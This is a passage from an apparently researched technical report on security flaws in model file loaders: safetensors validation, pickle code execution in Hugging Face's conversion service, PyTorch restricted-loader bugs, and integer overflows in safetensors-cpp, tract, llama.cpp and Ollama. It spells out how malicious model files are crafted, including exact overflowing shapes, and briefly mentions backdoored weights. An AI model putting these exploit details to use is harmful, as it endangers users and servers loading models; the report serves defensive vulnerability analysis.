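The report is more useful as a warning to people who write other tools. If a program stored tensors in a table keyed by start offset, the second tensor at offset 0 would replace the first. If the real tensor was the one replaced, the program would read a different model from the one other programs read. The report says this could affect scanners and programs that cache, deduplicate or patch model files, but it doesn't name a real program that fails this way.

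### NaN and infinity

Finding 10 is that the library lets tensors contain NaN and infinity. Both can spread through a model's calculations until its output is useless. NaN also isn't equal to itself, so a program that compares two identical copies of a model number by number may report a difference.

Dahlgren and colleagues asked for documentation, which Hugging Face added, and for example files for testing other parsers. They didn't ask the library to reject these values. A check in the loader would have to read every number in the file, which would defeat lazy loading. It would also reject some legitimate tensors, such as masks that use negative infinity to mark positions a model should ignore. And it would do little to stop an attacker, who can also ruin a model with ordinary numbers.

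### What the reviewers wanted and what changed

Besides fixes for individual findings, the reviewers recommended changes to the format itself. Hugging Face mostly responded with documentation:

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reject bytes after the last tensor | Hugging Face added the check |
| Prohibit repeated names | The README has the rule, but version 0.7.0 seems not to enforce it for tensor names |
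| Reject empty tensors | Hugging Face added the check and then removed it |
| Document the treatment of NaN and infinity | The README has a note |
| Add a signature and a version number | No change, and files still begin with N |
| Replace JSON with a binary header | No change |
| Write a formal specification | The README describes the format in ordinary prose |

According to Docs.rs, version 0.3.1 already included the notes on repeated names, special values and empty tensors, so Hugging Face wrote them within about a month of the review.

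The reviewers suggested writing the formal specification in Kaitai Struct, a language for describing binary formats. A tool can generate parsers in several programming languages from one description, so the parsers should agree. This approach works poorly while the header is JSON. Judging by its file names, pysafetensors already used Kaitai in 2023, but it still passed the header to an ordinary JSON library, so its handling of repeated names depended on that library. The reviewers therefore wanted to replace the JSON as well.

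A signature would fix the first bytes of every file, so an attacker could no longer use the header length as another format's signature. It would also let programs recognize a safetensors file without relying on its name. But it wouldn't stop anyone from putting a ZIP archive in the last tensor. A version number would let parsers determine which rules apply to a file if Hugging Face changed the rules later.

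The main argument against these changes is compatibility. By April 2026 safetensors was the default format on the Hub, and Hugging Face still described the simple JSON header as intentional. If a new version put a signature before N, existing parsers would read the signature as a length. The Rust library would return `HeaderTooLarge` for any signature made of eight letters, but a parser without a cap on header length might try to allocate a huge amount of memory. New parsers would have to support both layouts for years, and each extra layout adds code that could contain mistakes.

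A person can read a JSON header in a text editor, and almost every programming language already has a JSON parser. A binary header would need its own lengths and counts, and a programmer writing a C parser by hand could forget to check them. Switching to binary might therefore fix the disagreement about names but introduce an out-of-bounds read. Generated parsers would reduce this risk, but Hugging Face can't make everyone use them.

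The compatibility argument is much weaker for repeated names. Python programs save models from dictionaries, which can't contain the same name twice, so ordinary safetensors files shouldn't have repeats. Hugging Face could make the library reject files with repeated names without changing the format and with little risk of breaking anyone's model.

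## Can code still run when people use safetensors?

In 2023 many models existed only as pickle files, so people had to convert them before using them as safetensors. Finding 8 concerns the conversion script, `convert.py`. The script had to open the pickle file first, so an attacker's code in that file could run during the conversion meant to remove it.

The script used `torch.load`, PyTorch's function for reading saved models. At the time, that function ran the full pickle machine unless the programmer turned on the `weights_only` option, and the script left it off. Dahlgren and colleagues noted that the script's documentation described the new file as "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it". That was true of the output, but the description didn't mention that the conversion itself was dangerous.

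The reviewers described a possible attack on the Hub. If Hugging Face ran the conversion script on its own servers, an attacker could upload a malicious model, have it converted, and run code there. The reviewers didn't know whether Hugging Face did this or what protections it had, so they left the severity undetermined.

### What "resolved" meant

The reviewers advised Hugging Face to warn users in the short term and, in the long term, to turn on `weights_only` or delete the script. Hugging Face followed only the short-term advice, adding a warning and confirmation prompt in pull request 219. The flaw therefore remained after it was marked "resolved", though users were now warned about it.

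That is a defensible answer for someone converting a file on their own computer, though the prompt is easy to get past. In a later version of the script on Hugging Face, pressing Enter counts as yes, and a command-line option skips the question.

The bigger problem is that the prompt only appears when someone starts the script from the command line. Hugging Face also offered the conversion as a web service, which ran the same code without the prompt. The prompt recommends that service to people who don't trust a file. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gave similar advice, saying that a bad file would harm the Hub instead of the user's computer, and that "we're equipped with dealing with it". So the warning directed users to send the files they trusted least to the kind of server that the reviewers had worried about.

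### The conversion service

To use the service, a person entered the name of a model repository, the Hub's folder for one model. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, converted it, and opened a pull request offering the safetensors copy to the repository's owner. The pull request came from an official Hugging Face account, SFconvertbot. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, including someone else's.

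The security company HiddenLayer tested Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024). Its researchers put harmless code in a PyTorch model and submitted the model, first to their own copy of the service and then to the real one. The code ran and could contact a server outside Hugging Face.

The service ran in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so there was little danger to Hugging Face's own systems. But the container also held the bot's access token. An attacker could have used it to send pull requests to any repository in the bot's name. Owners had good reason to accept them, because the bot had already made 42,657 contributions, including some accepted by Microsoft and Google. Google had accepted a pull request from the bot, and from nobody else, for an image model with 3.8 million downloads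 in the previous month.

An owner can't review such a change by reading it, because the file is a mass of numbers. The replacement could also have been a valid safetensors file with backdoored weights, which would pass every check in the Rust library.

HiddenLayer described two further attacks: altering models that other people converted later, and stealing the tokens of users who converted private models. The evidence for these is less direct. The researchers showed on their own imitation of the service that changes could persist, and they didn't take the bot's token. They saw no sign of tampering in the Google model, but they left open whether somebody had already used the flaw elsewhere.

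An attacker might not have needed the owner's approval. According to the bot's standard message, the demonstration on the model's page will run the converted file whether or not the owner accepts it. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes a related change to Transformers, the company's main library for running models. If a user requested safetensors and the repository had no such file, the library looked for an open pull request that contained one. If it found none, it requested a conversion from the service and loaded the result. Users who insisted on the safer format could therefore have relied on the service without knowing it.

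HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. Hugging Face's response is visible mainly in its code. An older version of the service's script calls `torch.load` without restrictions, while the current one sets `weights_only=True`. A user's copy of the script already had the new setting by June 2024, so Hugging Face seems to have taken the reviewers' long-term advice about a year after they gave it. The service was still running in March 2026, according to Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert* page.

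### Pickle with a restricted loader

The `weights_only` option is an alternative to safetensors that keeps the old pickle format but changes the program that reads it. mikaylagawarecki explains in *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies* that PyTorch rewrote the pickle loader so that a file can't import anything and can only call functions and classes on an approved list. The list covers what the loader needs to rebuild ordinary tensors. The restricted loader would stop at the first instruction of the file that prints "hello world", because `os.system` isn't on the list.

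The big advantage is that nobody has to convert any files. An old pickle file that contains only named tensors loads as before. A file that contains a complete model fails to load, and one with NumPy arrays or other unusual objects loads only if the user adds their types to the list. The error message includes instructions for adding them, which is convenient but probably leads some users to approve whatever types it lists.

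PyTorch made the restricted loader the default in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January. It had warned of the change since version 2.4. To explain why the change was needed, mikaylagawarecki cited an intern at ByteDance who had sabotaged model training by hiding code in saved files.

A restricted loader still runs an untrusted program. Its safety depends on whether every function on its list of allowed functions is harmless and every permitted opcode is implemented correctly, whereas a safetensors parser has no opcodes to restrict. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, describes safetensors as the safest option but also the most limited in what it supports.

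In April 2025, an advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database (2025) reported a flaw, found by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, that let attackers run code in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 even with `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6.0 didn't exist when Hugging Face changed its conversion script, so every PyTorch version the service could have used then was vulnerable. Although the script now followed the reviewers' advice, a sufficiently skilled attacker could still have run code on the service.

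### Memory corruption without a forbidden call

Zhou also received credit for CVE-2026-24747, a flaw that doesn't depend on calling a forbidden function. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) According to *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, 27 January 2026), a crafted file could corrupt memory under `weights_only=True` and potentially run an attacker's code. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and gives two causes.

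One flaw concerns the opcodes SETITEM and SETITEMS, which put values into a dictionary. The restricted loader had to allow them because a model's weights are a dictionary of named tensors. But it didn't check that the object receiving the values was a dictionary, and using these opcodes on other kinds of object could corrupt memory.

The other cause is a mismatch of sizes. A PyTorch file is a ZIP archive in which the pickle part describes the tensors and separate parts hold their numbers. The pickle part declares how many numbers there are, and the loader didn't properly compare this figure with the data in the archive. Suppose a file declares 1,000 32-bit numbers but contains only four. The tensor should take up

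1,000 × 4 = 4,000 bytes,

but the file supplies 16. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, describes what follows from such a mismatch: PyTorch reserves a small buffer and returns a tensor that can read and write far beyond it. In this example, up to 3,984 bytes of neighbouring memory would be exposed.

The approved list doesn't help here, because the file uses only approved functions. A size comparison like the one in the safetensors library would have helped. The flaw closely resembles findings 1 and 2, but the outcome is worse because PyTorch handles tensor memory in C++, without Rust's automatic bounds checks.

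PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. In an assessment dated 30 January, CISA listed no known exploitation (MITRE, 2026).

It is less clear how much protection PyTorch now promises. Cherny, who works for the security company Cato Networks, reported a size mismatch on 23 December 2025. PyTorch closed the report as out of scope on 29 January, two days after the advisory rated what looks like the same problem as highly severe. PyTorch's current *torch.load* documentation warns "Never load data from an untrusted source", even though the restricted loader is the default. Sparse tensors store only the non-zero entries and their positions. According to the documentation, the loader now always verifies those positions to prevent out-of-bounds reads, which slows loading somewhat. Each extra kind of object that a format can hold needs a similar check.

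### What else is in the repository

When EleutherAI and its partners announced the 2023 review, they wrote that installing the library was "likely to be the only thing needed to run safetensors files safely". This is fairly accurate for loading weights with the Rust library. But a program also needs the model's architecture, which comes in separate files that the rules of safetensors don't apply to. A repository usually describes the architecture in a `config.json` configuration file, and may also include Python files if the architecture is new.

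Transformers runs a repository's Python code only if the user allows it through a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Other programs have repeatedly ignored the user's choice. According to a January 2026 advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database, vLLM, which companies use to run language models on servers, executed Python code named in a model's configuration even when the setting was off. A later advisory covers two places where vLLM's code always set `trust_remote_code` to "on", and it mentions another such flaw from 2025. Cherny found the same problem in NeMo, NVIDIA's software for building language models.

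Transformers itself has had a milder problem. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a Python file from the repository to the user's disk before asking for permission, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). The library didn't run the file without consent, but the file stayed on disk if the user refused, and a later load might pick it up. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, knew of no patch as of 1 September 2026.

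In all these cases the repository contains Python code, which a cautious user could look for. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, the research arm of a security company, showed in January 2026 that a configuration file can be enough to run code. It examined NeMo, Salesforce's research library Uni2TS, and ml-flextok, a research library from Apple and a Swiss university. All three passed settings from the model to `instantiate`, a function in a configuration tool called Hydra. The programmers used `instantiate` to create objects from their own libraries, but it will call any function named in the settings, with the arguments given there. Pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes do essentially the same thing, so the libraries had pickle's central weakness even though the settings were plain text.

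Uni2TS and ml-flextok load only safetensors weights, but malicious text in a model's files could still cause code to run. That text was in `config.json` for Uni2TS, while for ml-flextok it could be in the `__metadata__` field of the safetensors file itself. The safetensors file was still valid, and the code ran because ml-flextok passed the metadata to Hydra.

Unit 42 reported the flaws to the developers in April 2025, and all three groups have since restricted what a configuration can name. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models using these flaws. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on the Hub, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. That doesn't make them vulnerable, but developers could make the same mistake in any of these libraries.

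### Six flaws in "safe" loaders

Digregorio and colleagues studied this problem more systematically. They read the official documentation of five popular machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites, and recorded what each method stores and any security claims made for it. They then chose the two methods that stored complete models and were advertised as offering protection, and searched their source code by hand. These were the "safe mode" of Keras and Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of model. Both describe models in JSON.

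All six of the code-execution flaws they found were in these two tools, three in each:

| Tool | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The configuration could name a function from outside Keras as if it were a layer | 3.9 |
| Keras | A layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | A later update |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, and users got no warning | 3.11.3 |
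| Skops | The loader used a field that it hadn't included in the security check | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | The loader checked one function name and then called a different one | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | A tool for documenting models silently switched to a pickle-based loader | 0.13.0 |

With permission from Hugging Face, the researchers uploaded their test files to the Hub weeks after the flaws became public. The Hub's scanners caught some of them, but the Hub labelled two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. Such labels affect how comfortable people are with loading a model. In a survey of 53 practitioners, the average comfort rating for loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the rating for PyTorch rose from 5.9 to 7.0 with `weights_only`. The sample is small, and the researchers treat the results as indicative only.

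They conclude that no file format can guarantee security, because safety depends on what the file contains and how the loader processes it. A Google security team that handled one of the reports said that "models are code".

This seems right for complete models, but it is too broad for safetensors, which the study didn't test. Hugging Face is behind both Skops and safetensors, and both use JSON, but a safetensors header can't name a function for its loader to call, as a Skops file can. A format can therefore offer a guarantee if it covers only the weights.

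Digregorio and colleagues make the better objection that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem" to the code for the architecture. How much this matters depends on where the user gets that code. The user gains little if it comes from the same stranger's repository as the weights, but if it comes from Transformers, the user relies on one widely used library instead of on every person who uploads a model. Unit 42 judged that Hugging Face's core libraries handle configuration files securely, because they accept only simple values such as numbers and text and pass them to a fixed set of classes.

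## How can a safetensors file corrupt memory in a C or C++ parser?

C and C++ don't check bounds automatically, so a false size in a safetensors file is more dangerous in them than in Rust.

Memory corruption usually happens in two steps. First, the parser accepts a header in which a tensor's shape doesn't match the size of its data. Then the calling program allocates memory based on one of these and uses the other to decide how many numbers to read or write.

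The Rust library prevents this by requiring the shape, the offsets and the file's length to agree. A C parser might compare them using arithmetic that wraps around, or leave the comparison to the calling program, whose developer may not know it is needed.

Two reports from 2026 describe these two mistakes in safetensors-cpp, a third-party parser that the developer syoyo put on GitHub in October 2023. A copy of its README from December 2024, kept by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, describes the library as secure and its code as fuzz-tested. The project had 45 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) at the time, so it was fairly obscure. The library is convenient to add to a C++ project because it is a single file. That file has more than 4,600 lines, partly because it includes its own JSON parser and number-conversion code.

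### A shape that wraps to four numbers

The first report, from February 2026, is *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files*. The heap is the memory from which a program reserves buffers while it runs. The flaw is in `get_shape_size`, a function that multiplies a tensor's dimensions together and stores the result in a 64-bit variable without checking whether it fits.

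The reporter's test file declares a tensor of 32-bit numbers with three dimensions. Two are a little over 4 million and the third is about 211 trillion. Their exact product is

3 × 2⁹⁰ + 2⁷⁰ + 4,

or about 3.7 × 10²⁷. A 64-bit variable keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴. Both 3 × 2⁹⁰ and 2⁷⁰ are exact multiples of 2⁶⁴, so they disappear, and the function returns 4.

The project's validation function, `validate_data_offsets`, then multiplies this 4 by the size of one number:

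4 × 4 = 16 bytes.

The header's offsets also give 16 bytes, and the 128-byte file contains 16 bytes of data, so validation succeeds. The Rust library rejects the file with `ValidationOverflow`, because Hugging Face fixed the same mistake in 2023 after Trail of Bits reported it as finding 2.

The reporter kept every dimension below 2⁵³ so that a JSON parser storing numbers as floating-point values would read them exactly. This seems to matter for safetensors-cpp, whose to-do list includes replacing its floating-point number reader with one for whole numbers. By contrast, a floating-point parser would round the dimension 2⁶² + 1 from the earlier Rust example to 2⁶². Multiplying that by 4 would wrap to 0 instead of 4, so the shape would no longer match the 16 bytes in the offsets.

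In December 2024, the same to-do list had an unticked entry for a "strict `shape` size check". The entry gives no details, but syoyo may have known about the gap more than a year before the report.

### Where the bad write happened

Loading the 128-byte file didn't corrupt any memory. The out-of-bounds write happened in a test program the reporter wrote to show what an application might do after loading the file.

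The test program reserved 16 bytes, enough for the four numbers that `get_shape_size` had counted. It then looped over the first dimension, writing one number at each of 4,194,305 steps. The fifth number landed just past the end of the buffer. The reporter had compiled the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that marks the memory around each buffer as off limits, and it stopped the program there. Without it, the loop would have gone on to write up to

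(4,194,305 − 4) × 4 = 16,777,204 bytes

past the end, unless the operating system stopped it first.

In the comments of a test program for the same flaw, rez0 lists other possible outcomes, including an enormous request for memory and out-of-bounds reads. The outcome depends on which figures the application uses:

| What the application does | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the count of 4 for both the buffer and the loop | No memory error, but it loads only four numbers |
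| Uses 4 for the buffer and the dimensions for the loop | An out-of-bounds write, as in the test program |
| Reads the data in place and uses the dimensions for the loop | An out-of-bounds read |
| Reserves space for the third dimension alone | A request for about 844,000 gigabytes, which would normally fail |
| Multiplies the dimensions itself and checks for overflow | An error message |

An application that multiplied all three dimensions in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would get 4, as the library did, and so would request too little memory. The enormous request must come from a different calculation, such as the one in the fourth row.

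The dangerous combination in the second row is plausible. An application that converts a model's 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones could reasonably get the count from the library, reserve a buffer of that size, and then go through the tensor row by row and column by column. In a correctly written file, the two counts are always equal. The programmer may also have called the validation function first, as the README's example does.

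It's therefore fair to blame the library, even though the bad write was in somebody else's code. But an application is vulnerable only if it uses safetensors-cpp and mixes the two counts, so the report overstates the problem when it calls any C++ application that loads untrusted models vulnerable. The reporter named no real application that does both, and didn't demonstrate code execution, which the report lists as a potential result.

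A simple size check would catch this file, although the report describes it as indistinguishable from a legitimate one unless the validation code accounts for overflow. If a tensor has no zero in its shape and each number takes at least one byte, no dimension can be larger than the number of bytes of data. Here the first dimension is over 4 million, but there are only 16 bytes of data.

### A fix that returns zero

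The reporter suggested making `get_shape_size` return 0 whenever the multiplication would overflow. This works for the 128-byte file because a size of 0 doesn't match offsets that span 16 bytes.

But 0 is also the correct size of an empty tensor. The 85-byte file that the old Rust library wrongly accepted has a shape of 2³² by 2³² and offsets of `[0,0]`. With the suggested fix, the function would return 0 for that shape, which matches the size given by the offsets, so the comparison would succeed. Unless some other check in safetensors-cpp rejects the file, a program would still receive a false shape. Rust's `checked_mul` avoids this ambiguity because it returns `None` on overflow instead of 0.

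### An address without a length

In July 2026 a second report, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, described a flaw in the project's newer, separate interface for C programs, which was then about seven months old. The reporter submitted the flaw to huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software.

The 75-byte test file declares a list of one million 32-bit numbers, which should take up

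1,000,000 × 4 = 4,000,000 bytes.

The offsets are `[0,4]`, and the file has only those four bytes of data. Nothing overflows this time, but the size implied by the tensor's shape and dtype doesn't match the offsets. A parser can detect the mismatch with one multiplication and one comparison.

The C interface's `csafetensors_validate` function makes this comparison. It also checks that each tensor ends within the data, and the project's tests confirm that it catches a file like this. But neither of the two loading functions calls it, so outside the tests it runs only if the calling program calls it explicitly. The Rust library's loader always runs `validate`, as the source on docs.rs shows.

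After loading the file, a program gets a tensor's data by calling `csafetensors_get_tensor_data`. This function checks that the tensor starts within the data, but not that it ends there, and it doesn't check the shape. It returns a memory address without a length, so the program must calculate from the shape how much to read. In the reporter's test, the program read past the four real bytes and AddressSanitizer stopped it. A program that read the full length implied by the shape would read 3,999,996 bytes beyond those four, or crash before finishing.

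The reporter proposed two remedies and suggested using either or both. The first is for the accessor to check where the tensor ends, since otherwise a tensor could run past the end of the file. This check wouldn't catch the test file, because its tensor correctly ends at byte 4 of a four-byte data section and the false value is in its shape. Only the second remedy, running the full validation whenever a program loads a file, would catch it.

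According to the report, the flaw allows reading but not writing, so it doesn't by itself let an attacker run code, and it affects only programs that skip the validation function. The reporter looked for programs that use the C interface and found none. But the project's own examples for that interface load a file and fetch a tensor without validating the file, and programmers tend to copy examples. The README's example for the older C++ interface does include the validation step.

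### What the fuzzer could see

The README's statement about fuzzing was accurate for the older code, but the project's fuzzer never called the newer C interface. According to the July report, the fuzzer tested only the older function for loading a file from memory.

That probably also explains why the February flaw went undetected. The 128-byte file loads successfully, so a fuzzer that only loaded it would have found nothing wrong. The same may have happened with Hugging Face's own fuzzer before the 2023 review. To find such flaws, a fuzzer has to use the tensors after loading them, for example by reading as many numbers as the shape declares.

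As of early December 2026, neither flaw appears to have a CVE number, and there is no public sign of a fix or a reply from syoyo, though the project may have changed its code without announcing it. Until a fix is confirmed, users of the library would be safer calling the validation function after every load and multiplying the dimensions again with an overflow check.

### Parsers that stop with an error

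Reports about two other third-party parsers describe crashes without memory corruption. In both cases the parser raised a Python exception, which ends the program unless the calling code handles it.

One is fastsafetensors, an alternative loader that operators can select in vLLM and in SGLang, another program for serving language models. *fastsafetensors header DoS* describes a file of about 80 bytes in which a tensor's `dtype` is the made-up name `NOTADTYPE`. The parser rejects the file before reading any tensor data. The Hub's page for the test file, however, lists the tensor type as "NOTADTYPE", so the code that displays model information evidently accepts names outside the format's fixed list.

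The other is oLLM, which runs language models downloaded from the Hub and has its own safetensors parser. *ollm (oLLM) header DoS* describes a 13-byte file whose header isn't valid JSON. The parser passes the header to a JSON library, and the library's exception ends the program.

Calling this a denial of service, as both reports do, seems an overstatement, because the parsers are right to reject these files and a program can catch the Python exception, skip the model and continue. The term is fair for a server that loads models for many customers, where one customer's bad file could interrupt the others if the operator hasn't handled the exception. For someone loading a model on a laptop, the result is little worse than an error message.

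### The same mistakes in other formats

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists several large projects that use the format, including MLX, a machine-learning library for Apple's chips, and llama.cpp, a C++ program for running language models. Neither seems to have a publicly confirmed memory flaw in code that reads safetensors files, nor does Ollama, a popular tool for running language models on a personal computer. All three have had flaws in code that reads other formats.

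CVELogic's *ml-explore mlx CVE Vulnerabilities* lists two vulnerabilities in MLX. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62608*, a malicious NumPy file could make MLX read 13 bytes past the end of a buffer. OSV's *CVE-2025-62609* (2025) describes the other, which involves GGUF, a binary model format that llama.cpp and Ollama also use. MLX read GGUF files with an outside library and used a memory address from that library without checking it, so a malicious file could crash the program. Version 0.29.4 of MLX fixed both vulnerabilities.

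The llama.cpp flaw resembles the first one in safetensors-cpp. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes an integer overflow in `ggml_nbytes`, the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. A GGUF file with suitable dimensions makes the function return a wrong size, and llama.cpp then writes past the end of a buffer when it processes the tensor. Both the miscalculation and the bad write are in llama.cpp, which is widely used, so the danger doesn't depend on a hypothetical caller. Red Hat considers remote code execution possible, although the flaw doesn't affect any of its currently supported products.

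Ollama's flaws resemble the second case, in which the header declares more data than the file contains. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes one in versions before 0.17.1. An attacker could send a server a GGUF file that overstates a tensor's size, and the server would read past the end of the data. OSV rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 because the attacker needs no account and can read data from the server's memory.

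An out-of-bounds read only leaks data if the attacker has a way to get the result back. CERT/CC describes how this could happen in Ollama, in an advisory on a related flaw, CVE-2026-5757. Ollama can quantize a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save space. If a file declares more numbers than it contains, the server reads neighbouring memory as though it were weights and writes it into a new layer of the model, from which an attacker may be able to extract it. A program that used the C interface of safetensors-cpp to convert models for strangers could leak memory in much the same way, though nobody has reported a case.

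These cases show that experienced developers make such mistakes in widely used programs, but not that the same projects' safetensors code contains them. That code may have no confirmed flaws because it is sound, or because researchers have spent more time on GGUF, llama.cpp's main format. Using JSON for the header doesn't prevent these mistakes, because both formats let a file declare a tensor's dimensions, and a parser has to multiply them whether they are stored as text or as binary numbers.

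### A pickle parser that runs no Python

In June 2026, four advisories described memory flaws in stable-diffusion.cpp, a C++ library for running image and video generators. All the flaws were in its code for reading PyTorch checkpoints, which are models saved in pickle format. The developers had written their own pickle parser in C++.

A parser like this doesn't need to execute a pickle file's instructions. It presumably reads the opcodes only to find out what tensors the file contains, and it has no Python modules from which to import `os.system`, so it avoids the danger pickle is best known for. But many opcodes come with text or numbers of varying length, and the parser didn't check those lengths properly, so it could still corrupt memory.

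OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026) concerns GLOBAL, the opcode that names a function to import. A line break ends each name, and the C++ parser searched for it to find out how long the name was. If there was none, the search returned −1, a common code for "not found", and the parser used this as the number of bytes to copy. Copying functions treat lengths as positive, so in 64 bits −1 becomes

2⁶⁴ − 1,

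about 18 billion billion bytes. In safetensors-cpp a huge number wrapped round to a small one, and here the conversion went the other way.

An opcode for text strings had a similar fault. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-47747*, the parser could treat the text's declared length as a negative number, which again turned into a very large one when the parser copied the text. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47749* describes a third heap overflow, also caused by a copy whose length the attacker controls. This overflow might allow code execution, depending on how the program's memory is arranged.

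The fourth advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-47748* (2026), describes out-of-bounds reads. After many opcodes, the parser moved forward by a number of bytes without checking that the file had that many left. A truncated file could make it read past the end, so an interrupted download might have been enough to trigger the bug. A fuzzer found crashes in under a second, which suggests that nobody had fuzzed this parser thoroughly before.

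The developers fixed all four flaws in one release, master-584-0a7ae07. For people who can't update, the MITRE entry and both OSV entries recommend avoiding checkpoints from untrusted sources and using safer formats such as safetensors where possible.

That advice is sensible because a safetensors file never reaches the faulty pickle code. A safetensors parser also has far fewer lengths to check: N, the shapes, the offsets and whatever its JSON parser handles. But stable-diffusion.cpp reads safetensors files with its own C++ code, so a user who switches formats still depends on that code to make the right checks.

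The developers changed the safetensors reader in the same commit that fixed the pickle parser. One of the affected functions listed in OSV, `read_u64`, reads an eight-byte number such as N, but OSV describes no flaw in the safetensors reader. The commit also changed a file from the image-generation part of the library, so some of the changes may just have been tidying.

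## Does writing the parser in Rust remove the risk?

In safetensors-cpp, an unchecked multiplication could make a tensor size wrap around, which let a test program write outside its memory. In 2026, researchers reported the same unchecked multiplication in two Rust libraries. The worst result demonstrated in Hugging Face's own library was a panic. In tract, a library for running neural networks, a program could read outside its memory because tract's unsafe code used a number from the file without checking it.

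### A false shape that no file can supply

The flaw in Hugging Face's library is an unchecked multiplication in `TensorView::new`. In a release build, the function accepts a shape of 2³² by 2³² with no data. Eric Gachara, who reported the flaw, rates it 7.5 out of 10, or "High", in *safetensors-poc*.

That score assumes that an attacker can cause the panic over a network, with no account and no help from a user. But the attack in the report starts with a program that calls `TensorView::new` with the attacker's shape, and loading a file never does this. The three functions in *safetensors/tensor.rs* that return tensors from a loaded file, `tensor`, `tensors` and `iter`, fill in the `TensorView` directly, using a shape that `validate` has already checked. A safetensors file with Gachara's shape would fail with `ValidationOverflow` before any of these functions ran.

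The false shape would have to come from somewhere else. For example, a converter might read a shape from an attacker's file in another format, call `TensorView::new`, and save the result as safetensors. The library would still catch the error in a release build, because saving a model also runs `validate` on the new header. The converter would panic only if it read part of the tensor through the view before saving it.

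Gachara names no program that does this, so "High" is hard to justify. The function should still use `checked_mul`, as he suggests and as `validate` does, because a program could pass the false shape to unsafe code.

### The same mistake with an out-of-bounds read

Tract, developed by the speaker company Sonos, reads several model formats, including NNEF, which stores a model as an archive containing a text description of the network and a separate file for each tensor. RustSec's *Integer overflow in tract-nnef NNEF tensor parser leads to out-of-bounds read* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in Rust packages, describes the vulnerability CVE-2026-55093.

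Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50729* (2026) reproduces the full report with a worked example. A file declares a tensor of 64-bit numbers with six dimensions:

33,955,849 × 7,005,787 × 359 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2⁶¹ + 7.

This count fits in a 64-bit variable. The overflow comes in the next step, when tract multiplies it by the 8 bytes that each number takes up:

(2⁶¹ + 7) × 8 = 2⁶⁴ + 56.

The result wraps round to 56. The file declares and contains 56 bytes of data, so tract's size check passes. Tract reserves 56 bytes, enough for seven numbers, but records the tensor's length as 2⁶¹ + 7.

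Only some large counts work for an attacker. A count of exactly 2⁶¹ fails because it wraps to 0 bytes, and tract treats a tensor with no bytes as empty. The count must also be a product of numbers below 2³², because NNEF stores each dimension in 32 bits.

Up to this point, tract has the same bug as `TensorView::new` and hasn't accessed any memory it shouldn't. The difference is in `as_slice_unchecked`, in docs.rs' *tract_data/tensor.rs*, which calls the unsafe function `from_raw_parts` to create a slice, Rust's view of a buffer. `from_raw_parts` accepts whatever length it is given, and tract passes the recorded length, 2⁶¹ + 7, instead of the buffer's real one.

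Rust still checks each position the program accesses, but now against the false length. The buffer holds only seven numbers, at positions 0 to 6. In the reporter's test, reading position 7 returned a value from neighbouring memory, and reading position 2⁴⁰ crashed the program. Tract also had a safe function that created slices the same way, so a programmer could read outside the buffer without writing unsafe code.

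According to RustSec, loading the model is enough to trigger an out-of-bounds read. While tract builds the model, it checks whether all the numbers in a constant tensor are equal, so that it can treat them as one number. The reporter's result casts some doubt on RustSec's claim. The check found that all the numbers were equal, but comparing 2⁶¹ + 7 numbers should have crashed the program long before the check finished. This is probably because Rust's loop calculates the address where the slice ends by again multiplying the count by 8, and that result also wraps, so the loop stops at the real end of the 56 bytes. If so, the check stayed inside the buffer by luck, although the slice itself still broke Rust's rules.

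The reporter did not achieve an out-of-bounds write or code execution, and a model that multiplied the tensor by itself ran without crashing. RustSec rates the flaw 6.1 ("Medium"). The developers fixed it in versions 0.21.16, 0.22.2 and 0.23.1 with `checked_mul`. They had added a size check for tensors in a compressed form in March 2026 but had missed ordinary tensors.

They may have missed another route. A July 2026 report, *tract (sonos) integer-overflow -> OOB read PoC*, describes the same multiplication in tract's loader for ONNX files. In its example, a single dimension of 2⁶¹ + 1 makes the size wrap to 8 bytes. The author had not run the file, so this evidence is weaker.

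| | `validate` in safetensors | `TensorView::new` in safetensors | NNEF loader in tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the multiplication checked? | Yes | No | Not before the fix |
| Can a model file reach it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which length limits later reads? | The buffer's | The buffer's | The false count |
| Result of a false shape | An error | A panic | Reads outside the buffer |

Comparing the two severity scores is therefore misleading, because the less dangerous flaw has the higher score. The tract score is calculated on the assumption that a user has to open the attacker's file. Under that assumption, a flaw that only causes a crash would score 5.5.

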